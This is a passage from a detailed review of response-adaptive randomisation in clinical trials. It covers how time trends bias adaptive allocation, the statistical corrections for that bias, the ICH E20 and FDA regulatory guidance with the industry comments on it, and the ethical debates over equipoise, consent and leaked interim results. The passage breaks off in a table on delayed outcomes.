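The Gittins theorem and the Lai–Robbins bound both assume that each arm's success rate is constant. If the rates drift, that assumption fails, and neither result shows how well a rule will perform.

For example, suppose treatment A's success rate is always 5 percentage points higher than B's. At first the rates are 35% and 30%, but B does better by chance early on, and the rule moves most patients to it. Later the rates rise to 55% and 50%. Most of A's patients were treated early, so its observed success rate stays near 35%, while B's climbs towards 50%. A now looks much worse than B, even though it is better. A low-regret rule rarely assigns patients to the arm that looks worse, so this error may take a very long time to correct.

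Researchers have proved other results for bandits whose success rates change, but these limit the number of successes lost during the trial and do not make the final comparison between treatments valid.

Recent work on trials often still assumes that success rates stay constant over time. Pin and colleagues assumed this, along with prompt outcomes, to keep the mathematics tractable when they derived their formula for the length of a burn-in. Their simulations also had no time trends.

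### Adapting in blocks

The most direct defence is to change the odds only between blocks of patients and to compare the arms within each block. The odds are fixed inside a block, so even a sudden change halfway through affects both arms alike. The analyst then averages the differences:

d = Σ wₖ (p̂₁ₖ − p̂₀ₖ), with wₖ proportional to 1 / (1/n₀ₖ + 1/n₁ₖ)

Here p̂₀ₖ and p̂₁ₖ are the observed success rates on the control and the new treatment in block k, and n₀ₖ and n₁ₖ are the corresponding numbers of patients. This method, called a stratified analysis, gives less weight to blocks with lopsided splits because they are less informative.

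In an extreme example from Proschan and Evans, a trial of 20 patients assigns the first ten to treatment and control at 9:1 and the last ten at 1:9. Nine of the ten treated patients therefore come early, and nine of the ten controls come late. Comparing patients only within each half removes the bias from any change between the halves, but the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/9 + 1/1, instead of 1/5 + 1/5 with an even split. The trial would need 2.8 times as many patients to keep the same power.

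Few trials would swing from one extreme to the other like that. In the 400-patient example above, the stratified comparison is as precise as an equally randomised trial of 350 patients, so it would need about 14% more patients to match equal randomisation. Roughly half of that loss comes from having 250 patients in one arm and 150 in the other, and would occur even without a trend. The other half comes from comparing patients only within the same period.

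Chandereng and Chappell simulated two-arm trials of 200 patients, using Thall and Wathen's softened Thompson rule and a Bayesian analysis stratified by block. In the trials with a trend, success rates rose by 25 percentage points in both arms. The last two columns are for trials with that trend and starting success rates of 25% and 45%.

| Number of blocks | Type I error, no trend | Type I error, with trend | Extra patients on the better arm | Power |
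|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal randomisation) | 5% | 5% | 0 | 89% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 68 | 86% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 102 | 83% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 122 | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 124 | 32% |
| Updated after every patient, not stratified | 7% | 14% | 125 | 90% |

The trend doubled the rate of false positives, but stratification removed almost all of that increase. Designs with many blocks had other problems. The 20-block design had too many false positives even without a trend. In the 100-block design, each block held two patients, and a block added nothing to the comparison if both received the same treatment.

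Four blocks seem a reasonable compromise, since they achieved most of the possible shift towards the better treatment while reducing power by six percentage points. But the type I error was 8%, and lowering it to 5% would reduce power further. When the same researchers used the RSIHR target with a conventional test, four blocks kept the error at 5% but put only 19 more patients on the better arm.

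### Korn and Freidlin's objection

Korn and Freidlin accept that a stratified analysis removes the false positives, but object that it also removes the reason for adapting. According to Robertson and colleagues, Korn and Freidlin showed that a stratified trial could need more patients and raise the chance of a patient getting the inferior treatment. Proschan and Evans make the same case and advise against RAR in long trials and in infectious diseases. They agree that a burn-in reduces the dangers, but they would extend it to the entire trial and so never adapt.

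One reply is that Korn and Freidlin tested only one family of rules. In the commentary published with the rediscovered letter by Zhu and colleagues, Villar adds that Korn and Freidlin's simulations did not allow early stopping, and that RAR is likely to work best with it. This is a fair objection to drawing a general conclusion about RAR from their results, but it does not show that a two-arm trial using RAR could correct for a trend and still do much better than one without RAR.

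The stronger reply concerns trials with several arms. *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends* simulates trials of 240 patients with a control and four new treatments, where the goal is to find the best treatment and compare it with the control. Every design assigned the first 48 patients at fixed odds. The adaptive designs then changed the allocation or dropped arms after every 24 patients. When the statistical model included time, response-adaptive randomization did far better than fixed allocation, even when there was a time trend.

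However, dropping arms according to the probability that each was best did about as well as RAR. The simulations therefore show that a trial with several arms can adapt its allocation despite a trend, but they don't show that it needs RAR to do so. The simulated trends also shifted outcomes in all arms together, and a standard adjustment for time can handle trends of that kind.

### Modelling time

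Instead of comparing patients only within blocks, an analyst can estimate the trend and subtract it. For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + βₜ × time + β₁ × treatment

where p is the chance of success, βₜ measures the trend and β₁ measures the treatment's effect. The analyst can add terms for patient characteristics such as smoking. In the biomarker example, including the biomarker cut the Gittins rule's type I error from about 17% to about 6%. This works only if someone has recorded the characteristic that changed.

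Testing for a trend first and adjusting only if one appears would be unwise, because the test can miss a real trend. In trials of 100 patients where success rates rose by 24 percentage points, *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* found that the model detected the trend in 40% of equally randomised trials and in only 18% of those using the Gittins rule. The model also assumes that the trend has a particular shape, here a steady rise. If an arm has only a few patients and treatment fails for all of them, the usual estimates become unstable and need a further correction.

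*COVID-19 pandemic surges can induce bias in trials using response adaptive randomization* (Yarnell, Fowler and colleagues, 2022) simulated four-arm trials with changes in mortality based on data from New York, Spain and Italy. These changes were larger than any that earlier simulations had tested. The bias in the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, ranged from 0.3% to 11%. It was largest when there was a surge, the treatment was effective and the analysis didn't adjust for time. Adjusting for time reduced the bias without adding false positives. This weakens the case for a blanket ban on response-adaptive randomization in epidemics, at least for trials with several arms.

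A trial can also account for the time trend in the model that sets a patient's chances of getting each treatment. Robertson and colleagues describe one such method, which controlled type I error and reduced bias but again lost power.

### Re-randomisation tests

A re-randomisation test, which reruns the allocation rule on the recorded outcomes, needs no model of the trend. Simon and Simon, in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, proposed such tests for trials where patients' unknown characteristics change over time. Villar, Bowden and Wason applied one to the Gittins rule, and the test's type I error stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% whether success rates were stable or rose by 24 percentage points.

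They also compared the power of different analyses in two-arm trials of 150 patients. The starting success rates were 30% and 70%, and the trend raised success rates by 16 points.

| Allocation and analysis | Power |
|---|---|
| Equal randomisation, time in the model | Over 99% |
| Gittins rule, ordinary test | 95% |
| Gittins rule, time in the model | 74% |
| Gittins rule, re-randomisation test | 60% |

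The ordinary test's 95% power is misleading because the test counts part of the trend as a treatment effect. Without a trend, its power was 81%. The Gittins rule still gave 88% of patients the better treatment and produced 24 more successes than equal randomisation. But in two trials out of five, the re-randomisation test would have failed to detect even a treatment that more than doubled the success rate.

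### Protecting the control arm

The controlled Gittins design keeps the control arm's share of patients fixed and adapts only the shares of the other arms. In simulations by Villar, Bowden and Wason, its type I error stayed near 5% even with large trends over time and an ordinary test.

This protection is not perfect in principle. Suppose a trial has a control and two useless treatments, A and B, with 50 patients each in period 1. Success rates in all arms then rise from 30% to 50%, and the rule assigns 90 of the next 150 patients to A. If the control gets only 10 of them, A appears 9.5 points better than the control. If the control gets 50, the false difference falls to 2.9 points. The control then has equal numbers of early and late patients, but A still has more late patients than early ones. Adjusting for time as well would remove the remaining difference. In the thesis *Adaptive Randomization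 Ratios in Multi-arm Clinical Trials*, Garcia likewise found that a stratified analysis largely removed the problems caused by trends.

The controlled Gittins design also kept its power advantage when there was a trend. In the 200-patient biomarker trials, Villar, Bowden and Wason also tested a case where one treatment worked, and included the biomarker in the analysis.

| Rule | Expected successes | Power |
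|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 117 | 70% |
| Randomised Gittins rule | 135 | 37% |
| Controlled Gittins | 126 | 77% |

### When the objection is decisive

In two-arm trials, the allocation rules least affected by trends over time are mostly those that offer trial patients little benefit. Trends barely affect RSIHR because it stays close to an even split, which is also why it saves so few patients from the worse treatment. More aggressive rules help more patients in the trial but need corrections that can greatly reduce statistical power. If a two-arm trial will run for years while care is changing, and its main purpose is to guide the treatment of many later patients, trends are a decisive objection to adapting the odds, and fixed odds with an option to stop early would be a better choice.

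The objection is much weaker for a short trial with quick outcomes and stable care, because there is little time for a trend to develop. The problem is also manageable in a trial with several arms that protects the control arm's share of patients, adapts in a few large blocks and adjusts for time. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, similarly suggests fixed or tightly restricted randomisation odds for two-arm trials. When several new treatments are compared with one control arm, it suggests using RAR among the new treatments and giving the control a fixed share of patients.

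Time trends are hardest to handle in trials of rare diseases. Recruitment can take more than three years, which gives trends time to develop, and a small trial may have too little statistical power to correct for them and still reach a clear result. But there may be few future patients to benefit from the findings, so the interests of patients in the trial carry more weight. A two-arm trial in such a disease could therefore reasonably use a rule that strongly favours the arm doing better so far, along with a re-randomisation test, if its investigators accept a high risk of an inconclusive result.

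## What drug regulators ask of adaptive allocation

A hospital team running its own trial can largely decide for itself whether response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) is worth the risks, but a company that wants to sell a new drug must also persuade regulators. No American or European rule forbids RAR, and regulators have published advice on using it. However, they ask for more evidence from a company that proposes RAR than from one that proposes fixed odds.

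### Guidance from 1998 to 2025

Regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). In 1998 ICH adopted E9, its general guideline on trial statistics. E20, ICH's newer draft guideline on adaptive designs, which FDA published for comment, cites E9 on two points that affect response-adaptive randomization (RAR). E9 discourages deterministic allocation, and it accepts Bayesian methods "when the reasons for their use are clear" and the conclusions are robust enough.

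The European Medicines Agency (EMA) followed in 2007 with a reflection paper on adaptive confirmatory trials. The agency treated control of type I error as a minimum requirement and warned companies not to use adaptation as a substitute for careful planning.

In a 2010 draft guidance, the FDA considered group sequential designs well understood and response-adaptive randomization (RAR) less well understood, and it urged caution about using RAR in trials meant to prove that a drug works. The final version, in 2019, dropped these categories and was more favorable to RAR. The FDA wrote that RAR does not generally raise type I error if the analysis suits the design, and that it works best when outcomes arrive quickly. The condition about the analysis is important because the ordinary test fails badly under some adaptive rules.

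Companies often use one large trial to apply for approval in several regions, so differences between regulators cause problems. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Rerhou Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025) described the earlier American and European documents as not fully harmonised. *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design* (Petavy and Rerhou Rantell, 2025) argued that without a common position, companies and regulators would struggle to plan multi-regional drug development with these designs. The British consultation notice, *ICH E20 Public Consultation* (2025), adds that regulators also lacked shared expectations about documentation.

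The ICH E20 draft, endorsed by ICH members in June 2025, is more cautious about response-adaptive randomization than the FDA's 2019 guidance. It allows companies to use the method, but most of its text on the method is about what can go wrong.

The regulators did not fully agree on Bayesian methods, which most response-adaptive trials use to set the odds of assigning a patient to each treatment. In a footnote to its copy of the draft, the FDA says the Bayesian section "is not fully harmonized" and asks for comments on when such methods are suitable. The FDA published a separate draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026.

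### What the E20 draft says about RAR

According to the guidance, RAR "is sometimes valued" because fewer participants get an inferior treatment and, in trials with yes-or-no outcomes, fewer treatments fail. Its "perhaps most concerning" problem is that a time trend can create a false effect when the odds of being assigned each treatment change during the trial. Regulators ask the company to consider how long the trial will last and how likely background care or the mix of patients is to change, and they single out fast-moving infectious diseases as a setting where such changes are likely.

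Statisticians have given less attention to another of the regulators' concerns, that a rule based on efficacy alone may assign too few patients to a treatment that works slightly less well but is much safer. Suppose a trial has 600 patients and three arms, and one drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. With 200 patients on that drug, the chance of observing the side effect at least once is 87%. If the rule assigns only 60 patients to it, the chance falls to 45%. The regulator would know too little about the safety of a drug that some patients might reasonably prefer.

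The drafters describe one form of RAR that they find easier to accept. The trial changes the odds at only one or a few interim analyses, and the company fixes in advance how much weight each stage will have in the final test. With two stages, such a test can be written as

Z = √w × Z₁ + √(1 − w) × Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ compare the arms using only the patients from the first and second stage, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the protocol specifies. With w at ½, this is the two-batch version of the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It controls type I error for the same reason, which is that the odds are constant within each stage.

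The weights have to be fixed because the first stage's results determine the second stage's split. If the weights followed the split, they would depend on those results too, and the guarantee could fail. Fixing them loses some precision when the second stage's split is lopsided. For a trial of 400 patients in two equal stages, the table gives the size of an equally randomised trial that would be just as sensitive. It assumes that the first stage is split evenly and that outcomes vary equally in both arms.

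| Split in the second stage | Best weights for the actual split | Weights fixed at ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 400 patients | 400 patients |
| 3:1 | 350 patients | 348 patients |
| 9:1 | 272 patients | 256 patients |

Most of the loss comes from the uneven split itself. Fixing the weights adds almost no loss at 3:1 and about 6% at 9:1, so a company that keeps the allocation odds moderate can have a valid test with little further loss.

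E20 also accepts re-randomisation tests, but warns that a trial using them might have less power than one with fixed odds. These tests have another drawback, which E20 does not state. E20 generally favours methods that let the trial's monitoring committee depart from the planned rule, for example when a safety problem appears. If the committee does so for reasons that nobody can program, the analyst no longer knows what to rerun. The weighted test still works, because it does not depend on how the committee chose the second-stage odds.

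Regulators are least receptive to deterministic rules, because someone may predict the next assignment. They give play-the-winner as their example, but the same objection applies to the Gittins index and dynamic programming. The bandit rules with the strongest proofs of optimality are therefore the ones regulators least want in a confirmatory trial. A company can use a randomised approximation, but then has to show by other means how well it performs.

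### What a company has to prepare

The guidance calls for "a clear and compelling justification" for any adaptive design, not only RAR. The company must explain why the medical setting calls for adaptation and compare the design with alternatives, including a non-adaptive one. The guidance suggests comparing power, expected sample size and how reliably the trial makes its adaptation decisions. It also says a confirmatory trial should generally have only a few, simple adaptations. A rule that updates the odds after every patient is close to the opposite of this advice.

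For most RAR designs, the comparison relies on simulation. In FDA's copy of the draft, the working group asks for a well-understood benchmark, such as a fixed or group sequential design, and for scenarios that cover the full range of plausible assumptions. It suggests that estimating type I error may require 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario. If the true error rate were 2.5%, an estimate from 100,000 runs would be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for the 10,000 runs that many published studies use.

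The number of scenarios grows quickly. A company that checks 20 success rates for the control, five time trends and three recruitment speeds has 300 scenarios. If it compares three designs, it needs 90 million simulated trials. Computers can handle that, but the company must also use earlier trials and medical knowledge to argue that it tested a wide enough range of values at small enough steps. The drafters note that nobody can simulate every situation in which a drug does nothing, so they expect companies to provide additional justification for any design whose error control depends on simulation.

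The simulation report has to include the assumptions and the clinical reasons for them, any custom code with instructions for running it, and worked examples of single simulated trials. It should generally also cover type I error, power, expected size and duration, the accuracy of confidence intervals, and the bias and error of the estimates. This list omits the number of patients who get the better treatment, so the standard comparison leaves out the main reason for using RAR and the measure on which it does best. A company is free to report that number as well.

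The company also needs a firewall, which keeps interim results away from the people running the trial. The drafters want at least one member of the data monitoring committee to be a statistician who knows the relevant adaptive methods. They want a separate group of statisticians, preferably outside the company, to prepare the interim analyses. If anyone at the company sees unblinded results, the company must record who saw what.

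With RAR, the odds of assignment can reveal results. Under Thall and Wathen's softened rule with c at ½, anyone who learns that the next patient has a 67% chance of getting the new treatment can work out that, based on the trial's data, that treatment has about an 81% chance of being better. The drafters therefore recommend that the system change the odds without involving the company. For adaptations in general, they also describe two ways to reveal less, which are to use rules in which a wide range of results leads to the same change and to keep the exact rule in a confidential document instead of the protocol.

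Companies must have all of this ready before the first patient joins, and the drafters want them to discuss the adaptations' effects with regulators during planning. A company running an ordinary two-arm trial can skip much of it.

### Why companies avoid a design that regulators permit

Discussing a design in advance does not guarantee that regulators will accept the result. According to the draft, the review after the trial will cover the validity of the simulations. Regulators will also check whether patients or results changed after each adaptation, and an unexpected difference may affect how they interpret the trial. A company could therefore follow all the advice it received and still have to defend its design after the trial, when it has the most to lose.

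As an invented example, suppose that approval is worth $1 billion to a company, and that an unusual design adds two percentage points to the risk that regulators reject the result or ask for another trial. The expected loss is $20 million. In the 200-patient example used earlier, the RSIHR split would produce about three more successes than an equal split, which helps those patients but gives the company almost nothing in return for the risk. Even if the company believed the added risk was far smaller, it could still prefer fixed allocation.

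The calculation can come out the other way when a trial has several arms. In one simulation by Villar and colleagues, the controlled Gittins design raised power by 12 percentage points. On the same assumptions, that would be worth $120 million if the drug works. But the company could probably get much of that gain by dropping the weaker arms at an interim analysis, which can do about as well as RAR. The E20 draft's section on selecting treatments this way also calls for proper error control, but it contains no warning about time trends.

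Early trials carry less of this risk, because a later trial will usually check their findings. The drafters allow more adaptations in exploratory trials and say that the protocol may only need to describe general principles instead of an exact rule. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that most RAR trials were at least partly phase II.

### Industry's complaint about a double standard

In February 2026 the EMA published 77 pages of comments on the draft. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that companies and industry groups praised the guideline overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

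The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) made this complaint most often. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), it argues that regulators dropped the old category of "less well understood" designs but now treat every adaptive design as if it belonged there. It points out that without interim analyses, a sponsor may learn only at the end of a trial that it should have stopped long before, and that patients received a worse treatment in the meantime. In one comment, EFPIA proposes reversing the disputed sentence so that a fixed design without interim analyses would need the clear and compelling justification.

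Other commenters were less hostile. The American drug company Regeneron agreed that adaptive designs need a compelling justification but wanted to reduce the required comparison with other designs. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, asked that the comparison be proportionate to the adaptation, since small and mid-sized companies would find it hardest to compare many candidate designs. It also said that the lack of an international guideline had been a hurdle.

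The comments on RAR show how far opinion is divided even within industry. EFPIA, which passed on remarks from many people, includes all of the following:

- The draft's concerns assume "a particularly naïve implementation" that nobody following current best practice would use when a trend is plausible.
- Time trends threaten every adaptive trial, so it is misleading to mention them only under RAR.
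- The warning about too few patients on a safer treatment should go, because the total size of an RAR trial is fixed.
- The guideline should say where RAR is useful, for example in very rare diseases where a large benefit is likely.
- RAR may strengthen the placebo effect in conditions such as pain, because patients who expect to get the better treatment may feel better whatever they receive.

Adapting in a few stages and comparing patients within each stage removes most of the bias, so the objection about naïve designs is partly right. But trials do not always follow best practice, and regulators must also write rules for careless companies. A trial that keeps its allocation odds fixed and adapts only by stopping early avoids this bias, so trends do not threaten every adaptive trial. Fixing the total number of patients does not help if the allocation rule assigns almost none of them to the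 safer drug.

EFPIA also complains that the draft gives no evidence for its warning about the power of re-randomisation tests. Guidelines of this kind rarely cite studies, but evidence exists. Villar and colleagues, for example, found a large loss of power with the Gittins rule. Milder rules lose less power, so the drafters were right to write only that such a design "might be less powerful".

The request to say where RAR is useful seems the best of these suggestions, because the drafters list many reasons not to use RAR and leave companies to guess when regulators might accept it. Two commenters from a European network for children's trials disagreed about a related passage on complex designs. One wanted it to say that RAR may be acceptable if simulations show that it controls type I error. The other thought the existing text was an adequate compromise.

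### The regulators' case

The drafters had already explained why adaptive trials carry a heavier burden. Ordinary analyses of these trials usually produce more false positives and biased estimates. For example, changing a trial's size in response to interim results can more than double the type I error rate. Stopping a trial early may also leave less evidence about safety. People who learn or guess the interim results may change which patients they enrol and how they treat them, in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

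Reviewers can also check an ordinary two-arm trial more easily than a new adaptive design, because the ordinary trial's behaviour follows from a standard formula they all know. With a new adaptive rule, the company knows far more than the reviewer about how the design behaves and which scenarios it left out, and it profits if the reviewer misses a problem. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company.

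Industry's complaint is strong for group sequential designs. The drafters accept that a carefully planned option to stop early "may add minimal uncertainty", so it is odd to ask for a compelling justification for it. The complaint is much weaker for RAR, because some RAR rules have produced errors that fixed odds could not. It would be a good idea to ask companies to justify fixed designs too, since they would have to explain why they did not plan an option to stop early. That would not make RAR easier to justify unless regulators also asked how many of the trial's own patients each design would help.

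### Where E20 stands

ICH publishes a draft guideline for comment and revises it, its assembly adopts the final version, and each regulator then implements it. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on the assembly's June 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. E20 was not among the guidelines adopted there, or among those on which working groups reported good progress. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* likewise names only one final guideline from that meeting, an annex on good clinical practice.

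The assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH revised ICH Q1 draft for consultation* reports that it adopted a guideline on the stability testing of drugs, "among other things". RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* also reports the adoption. Neither announcement mentions E20, which suggests that it was still a draft in early December 2026 but does not prove it. Regional guidance remains valid until ICH completes the process, so the friendlier 2019 FDA guidance still applies in the United States.

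### Do regulators block RAR?

Regulators are probably part of the reason few confirmatory drug trials use RAR. They ask for more work from a company that uses it and leave the company with more risk, while most of the benefit goes to patients whose outcomes are not part of the standard comparison. A company can therefore conclude that fixed odds are safer even if it doesn't expect regulators to ban RAR.

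Regulators' requirements can't explain most of the wider pattern of rarely using response-adaptive randomization (RAR). In 1985, Paneth and Wallenstein found that researchers had made little use of play-the-winner, more than twenty years before the EMA's paper and 25 years before the FDA's first draft. Exploratory trials, where regulators ask for much less, seldom use RAR either.

Publicly funded trials with no plan to license a drug are the best test, because their investigators don't need a regulator to accept the result as grounds for approval. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these trials use RAR, but the number can't exceed the total for RAR trials of every kind, which Wilson and colleagues put at 65. The earlier estimate assumed about 100,000 registered trials that could have adapted their allocation odds. If only a tenth of those were publicly funded with no licensing aim,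 there would be 10,000 such trials, and RAR trials would make up well under 1% of them even if all 65 were included.

Regulators may indirectly influence trials that don't need their approval. Many statisticians move between industry and universities, and funders and journals may borrow their idea of a sound trial from regulatory guidance. Some publicly funded investigators may also hope their results will support a new use for an old drug. But if regulators were the main obstacle, investigators who don't need their approval should use RAR noticeably more often, and there is little sign that they do. They still have to convince ethics committees, doctors and patients, and run the trial with fewer staff and less money than a drug company has.

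## Ethical objections, leaked results and the work of running an adaptive trial

Supporters of response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) usually defend it on the ethical ground that patients who join a trial should benefit from the results so far. Ethicists disagree about whether this argument works, and an ethics committee has to judge it whenever a team proposes the method. A team that gets approval must then collect outcomes fast enough to act on them, keep the results from leaking and convince the doctors who read the final report.

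### The case for shifting the odds

Partway through a trial, one treatment is usually ahead. The ethical argument for adaptive designs is that whoever assigns the treatments owes each new patient the best care that the evidence so far supports, so new patients should become more likely to get the treatment that is ahead.

The statistician Richard Royall accepted the duty but drew a different conclusion from it. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quotes his view that the next patient should get the leading treatment "not just with high probability, but with certainty". In the earlier example, the control succeeded in three of ten patients and the new treatment in five of ten, and Thompson's calculation estimates success rates of 33% and 50%. Equal randomisation then gives the next patient a 41.7% chance of recovery. Thall and Wathen's softened rule, which assigns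 the new treatment with 67% probability, raises that chance to 44.5%, and prescribing the new treatment outright raises it to 50%. RAR therefore delivers about a third of the improvement that the duty seems to require in this example.

Sim concludes that RAR does not really serve each patient individually. At most it serves the trial's patients as a group, because more of them get the better treatment. But if the total benefit matters, so do the later patients who will rely on the result, and in a common disease they far outnumber the participants. RAR can also be worse for the participants as a group. Lee, Chen and Yin found in *Worth Adapting?* that, at the same error rates, equal randomisation generally needed fewer patients and left fewer of them without a response. That comparison is somewhat unfair to RAR, since the extra patients in a larger trial would have been ill whether or not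 they enrolled.

Equal randomisation is also open to an objection, which Sim takes from Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang. The last patient to enter an equally randomised trial has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient treated after it ends has a much higher chance. The usual defence is that early results are too unreliable to count as knowledge, and that a planned interim analysis will stop the trial once they are convincing. This defence works well when one treatment has a small lead, but less well when it has a large lead that falls just short of the threshold for stopping.

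### Does RAR break equipoise?

Equipoise is the uncertainty that makes it acceptable to let chance pick a patient's treatment. Charles Fried, who first formulated the idea, meant the individual investigator's uncertainty. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which depends on uncertainty in the expert community. Under this version, a doctor with a firm preference may still randomise patients as long as experts disagree about which treatment is better.

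Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, argued that RAR's supposed ethical advantage does not hold up in two-arm trials or early-phase research. Scott Saxman made a related objection, which Sim discusses at length. Once the first results disturb equipoise and the rule shifts the odds in response, the investigators are knowingly giving some patients a treatment they consider inferior.

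The philosopher Alex London published the main reply in 2018. He argues that if 40% of experts would still prescribe treatment B, a patient who happened to see one of them would certainly get B, and nobody would call that substandard care. It therefore can't be wrong for a trial to assign B with a probability of 40%, 10% or any other figure. Robertson and colleagues similarly trace the objection to the assumptions that the assignment odds express one person's beliefs and that equipoise means an even balance of belief.

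The dispute continued in 2026, when Colin Begg, who had compared the five p-values from the Michigan trial, called RAR "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), including London, replied in *Rejoinder* that Begg's view would forbid randomising patients to a treatment that a large minority of experts recommend.

London's reply refutes the claim that RAR violates clinical equipoise, but it supports equal randomisation just as well. If any split is acceptable while reasonable experts disagree, equipoise gives no reason to change the split. London offers a further reason, which is that the odds of being assigned each treatment could match the share of experts who would choose it as evidence accumulates. A participant would then have the same chances as someone who picks a well-informed doctor at random. But the usual allocation rules do not measure expert opinion. If a trial's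 data give a new treatment an 81% chance of being better, all doctors might prescribe it, or none might until a larger trial confirmed the result.

Clinical equipoise also helps answer Sim's question to RAR's supporters about why evidence strong enough to shift the allocation odds isn't strong enough to stop the trial. Supporters can say that the trial should stop when the evidence would settle the disagreement among experts, and that the odds may shift before then. Someone who thinks any lead ends equipoise can't give this answer.

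Jonathan Kimmelman now applies equipoise differently. Kimmelman (2026), *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, argues that equipoise favours designs that yield as much information as possible per patient enrolled. In most two-arm trials that means roughly equal allocation, but it could favour RAR in a trial with several arms and a protected control. He also co-wrote Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, which came out of a workshop with 113 participants in Cambridge. It recommends that investigators justify every design, fixed or adaptive, by the value of the information, the harm to participants and its use of scarce resources.

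Many people who approve trials hold the stricter view of equipoise. *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization* surveyed members of institutional review boards, the committees that review the ethics of research on people. It classed 46 respondents as accepting unequal randomisation whatever the justification, 44 as accepting it only for methodological or safety reasons, and 58 as sceptical of it whatever the justification. Seventy-three respondents thought only balanced randomisation respects equipoise, while 26 thought the allocation ratio need not reflect uncertainty about the treatments. One respondent wrote that "unequal randomization indicates a bias that one treatment is better than another".

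That is true of Thompson sampling, whose odds reflect which arm looks better, but not of every unequal split. Neyman allocation favours the arm with more variable outcomes, and some trials use a 2:1 split to learn more about a new drug's safety. A committee with many sceptics could be less likely to approve an RAR trial, but the survey does not show how often committees have turned such trials down.

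### Early patients, late patients and consent

In the Michigan ECMO trial, the first infant had a 50% chance of receiving the new treatment and the tenth had a 91% chance. Saxman considers such differences unfair to patients who enrol early. Christopher Palmer, a supporter of adaptive designs, replies that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when people fall ill, whereas investigators choose how a trial distributes its benefits.

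Early patients are usually no worse off than in an ordinary trial, where they would also have even odds of getting the better treatment. The inequality arises because later patients get better odds, which is a weaker objection than harm to early patients would be. The objection is more serious if patients can choose when to join. Patients who can wait tend to be healthier, so the sickest would enrol first, when the odds are worst. The mix of patients would then become healthier during the trial, and this kind of time trend makes a leading treatment look better than it is. The problem doesn't arise in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, where patients can't delay enrolling.

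Consent is harder to settle. Participants in ordinary trials often don't understand that chance determines their treatment. In an adaptive trial, they would also have to understand that the odds change, that one treatment may be ahead only by chance, and that they may still get the one that is behind. Sim thinks investigators should tell new patients the current odds and update those already enrolled. But this would reveal interim results to everyone in the trial, and patients who learned that their treatment was behind might drop out.

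Some supporters hope that RAR will reduce the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a trial chooses treatment to suit the individual. The belief would be less wrong under RAR, since later patients are more likely to get the better treatment. Sim expects the opposite, because a patient who hears that the trial adapts to its results may assume that it is tailoring treatment to them. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, adds that the consent process must not imply that joining an adaptive trial is more likely to bring a direct benefit. Neither work tested these predictions about how patients would react.

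### What assignments can give away

Regulators want interim results kept confidential, but in a trial without blinding the assignments can hint at those results. Suppose a doctor sees eight of the last ten patients at one hospital get the new treatment. If each patient had a 50% chance of getting it, at least eight would get it 5% of the time. With an 80% chance, that happens 68% of the time, so the doctor has good reason to think the new treatment is ahead. A doctor who has seen only three patients learns much less. All three would get the new treatment 13% of the time with a 50% chance each, and 51% of the time with an 80% chance.

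Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials*, describe how this might happen in a trial of cooling after spinal cord injury. Staff know how long they cool each patient, so those at a busy hospital might notice that the computer keeps assigning longer durations. The risk is greatest when staff can see the treatment and one hospital enrols many patients. It is small when each of many hospitals enrols only a few, because nobody sees enough assignments to spot a pattern.

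A doctor who guesses the odds still can't choose who gets which treatment, provided the computer draws each assignment independently. But the doctor can change who enrols, for example by encouraging frail patients to join once they seem likely to get the favoured treatment. A stratified analysis can handle the resulting time trend. Blinding protects against biases that this analysis can't handle, which arise if patients on the losing arm drop out or if doctors judge outcomes more generously for a treatment they believe is winning.

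### When outcomes arrive too late

An adaptive trial can use a patient's outcome only after it has occurred and been recorded, checked and analysed. In *When to keep it simple*, Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap complain that methodological papers often assume outcomes are available immediately, which exaggerates the benefits of adaptation.

Their main example is Immunotace, a British trial of an immune therapy for liver cancer. The investigators planned to enrol 70 patients at two a month and to consider stopping early once 46 had been followed for a year. The 46th patient would have joined in month 23 and completed follow-up in month 35. By then all 70 patients would have enrolled, so stopping early would have protected no one. The investigators switched to a simpler design without the interim analysis. If they had enrolled one patient a month, the 46th would have completed follow-up in month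 58, with 12 patients still to enrol.

Immunotace was going to adapt by stopping, but the same arithmetic applies to RAR. If a trial has N patients, a burn-in of b patients and recruitment of r patients a month, the number whose odds can change is

N − b − r × (months until the outcome + months to process it)

An example trial has 200 patients, a burn-in of 40 and ten new patients a month, and processing takes two months. The last column assumes success rates of 30% and 50%, and randomisation odds that jump straight to 80:20 in favour of the better treatment.

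| Time until outcome | Enrolled before the odds can change | Patients left | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 78 | 122 | 7 |
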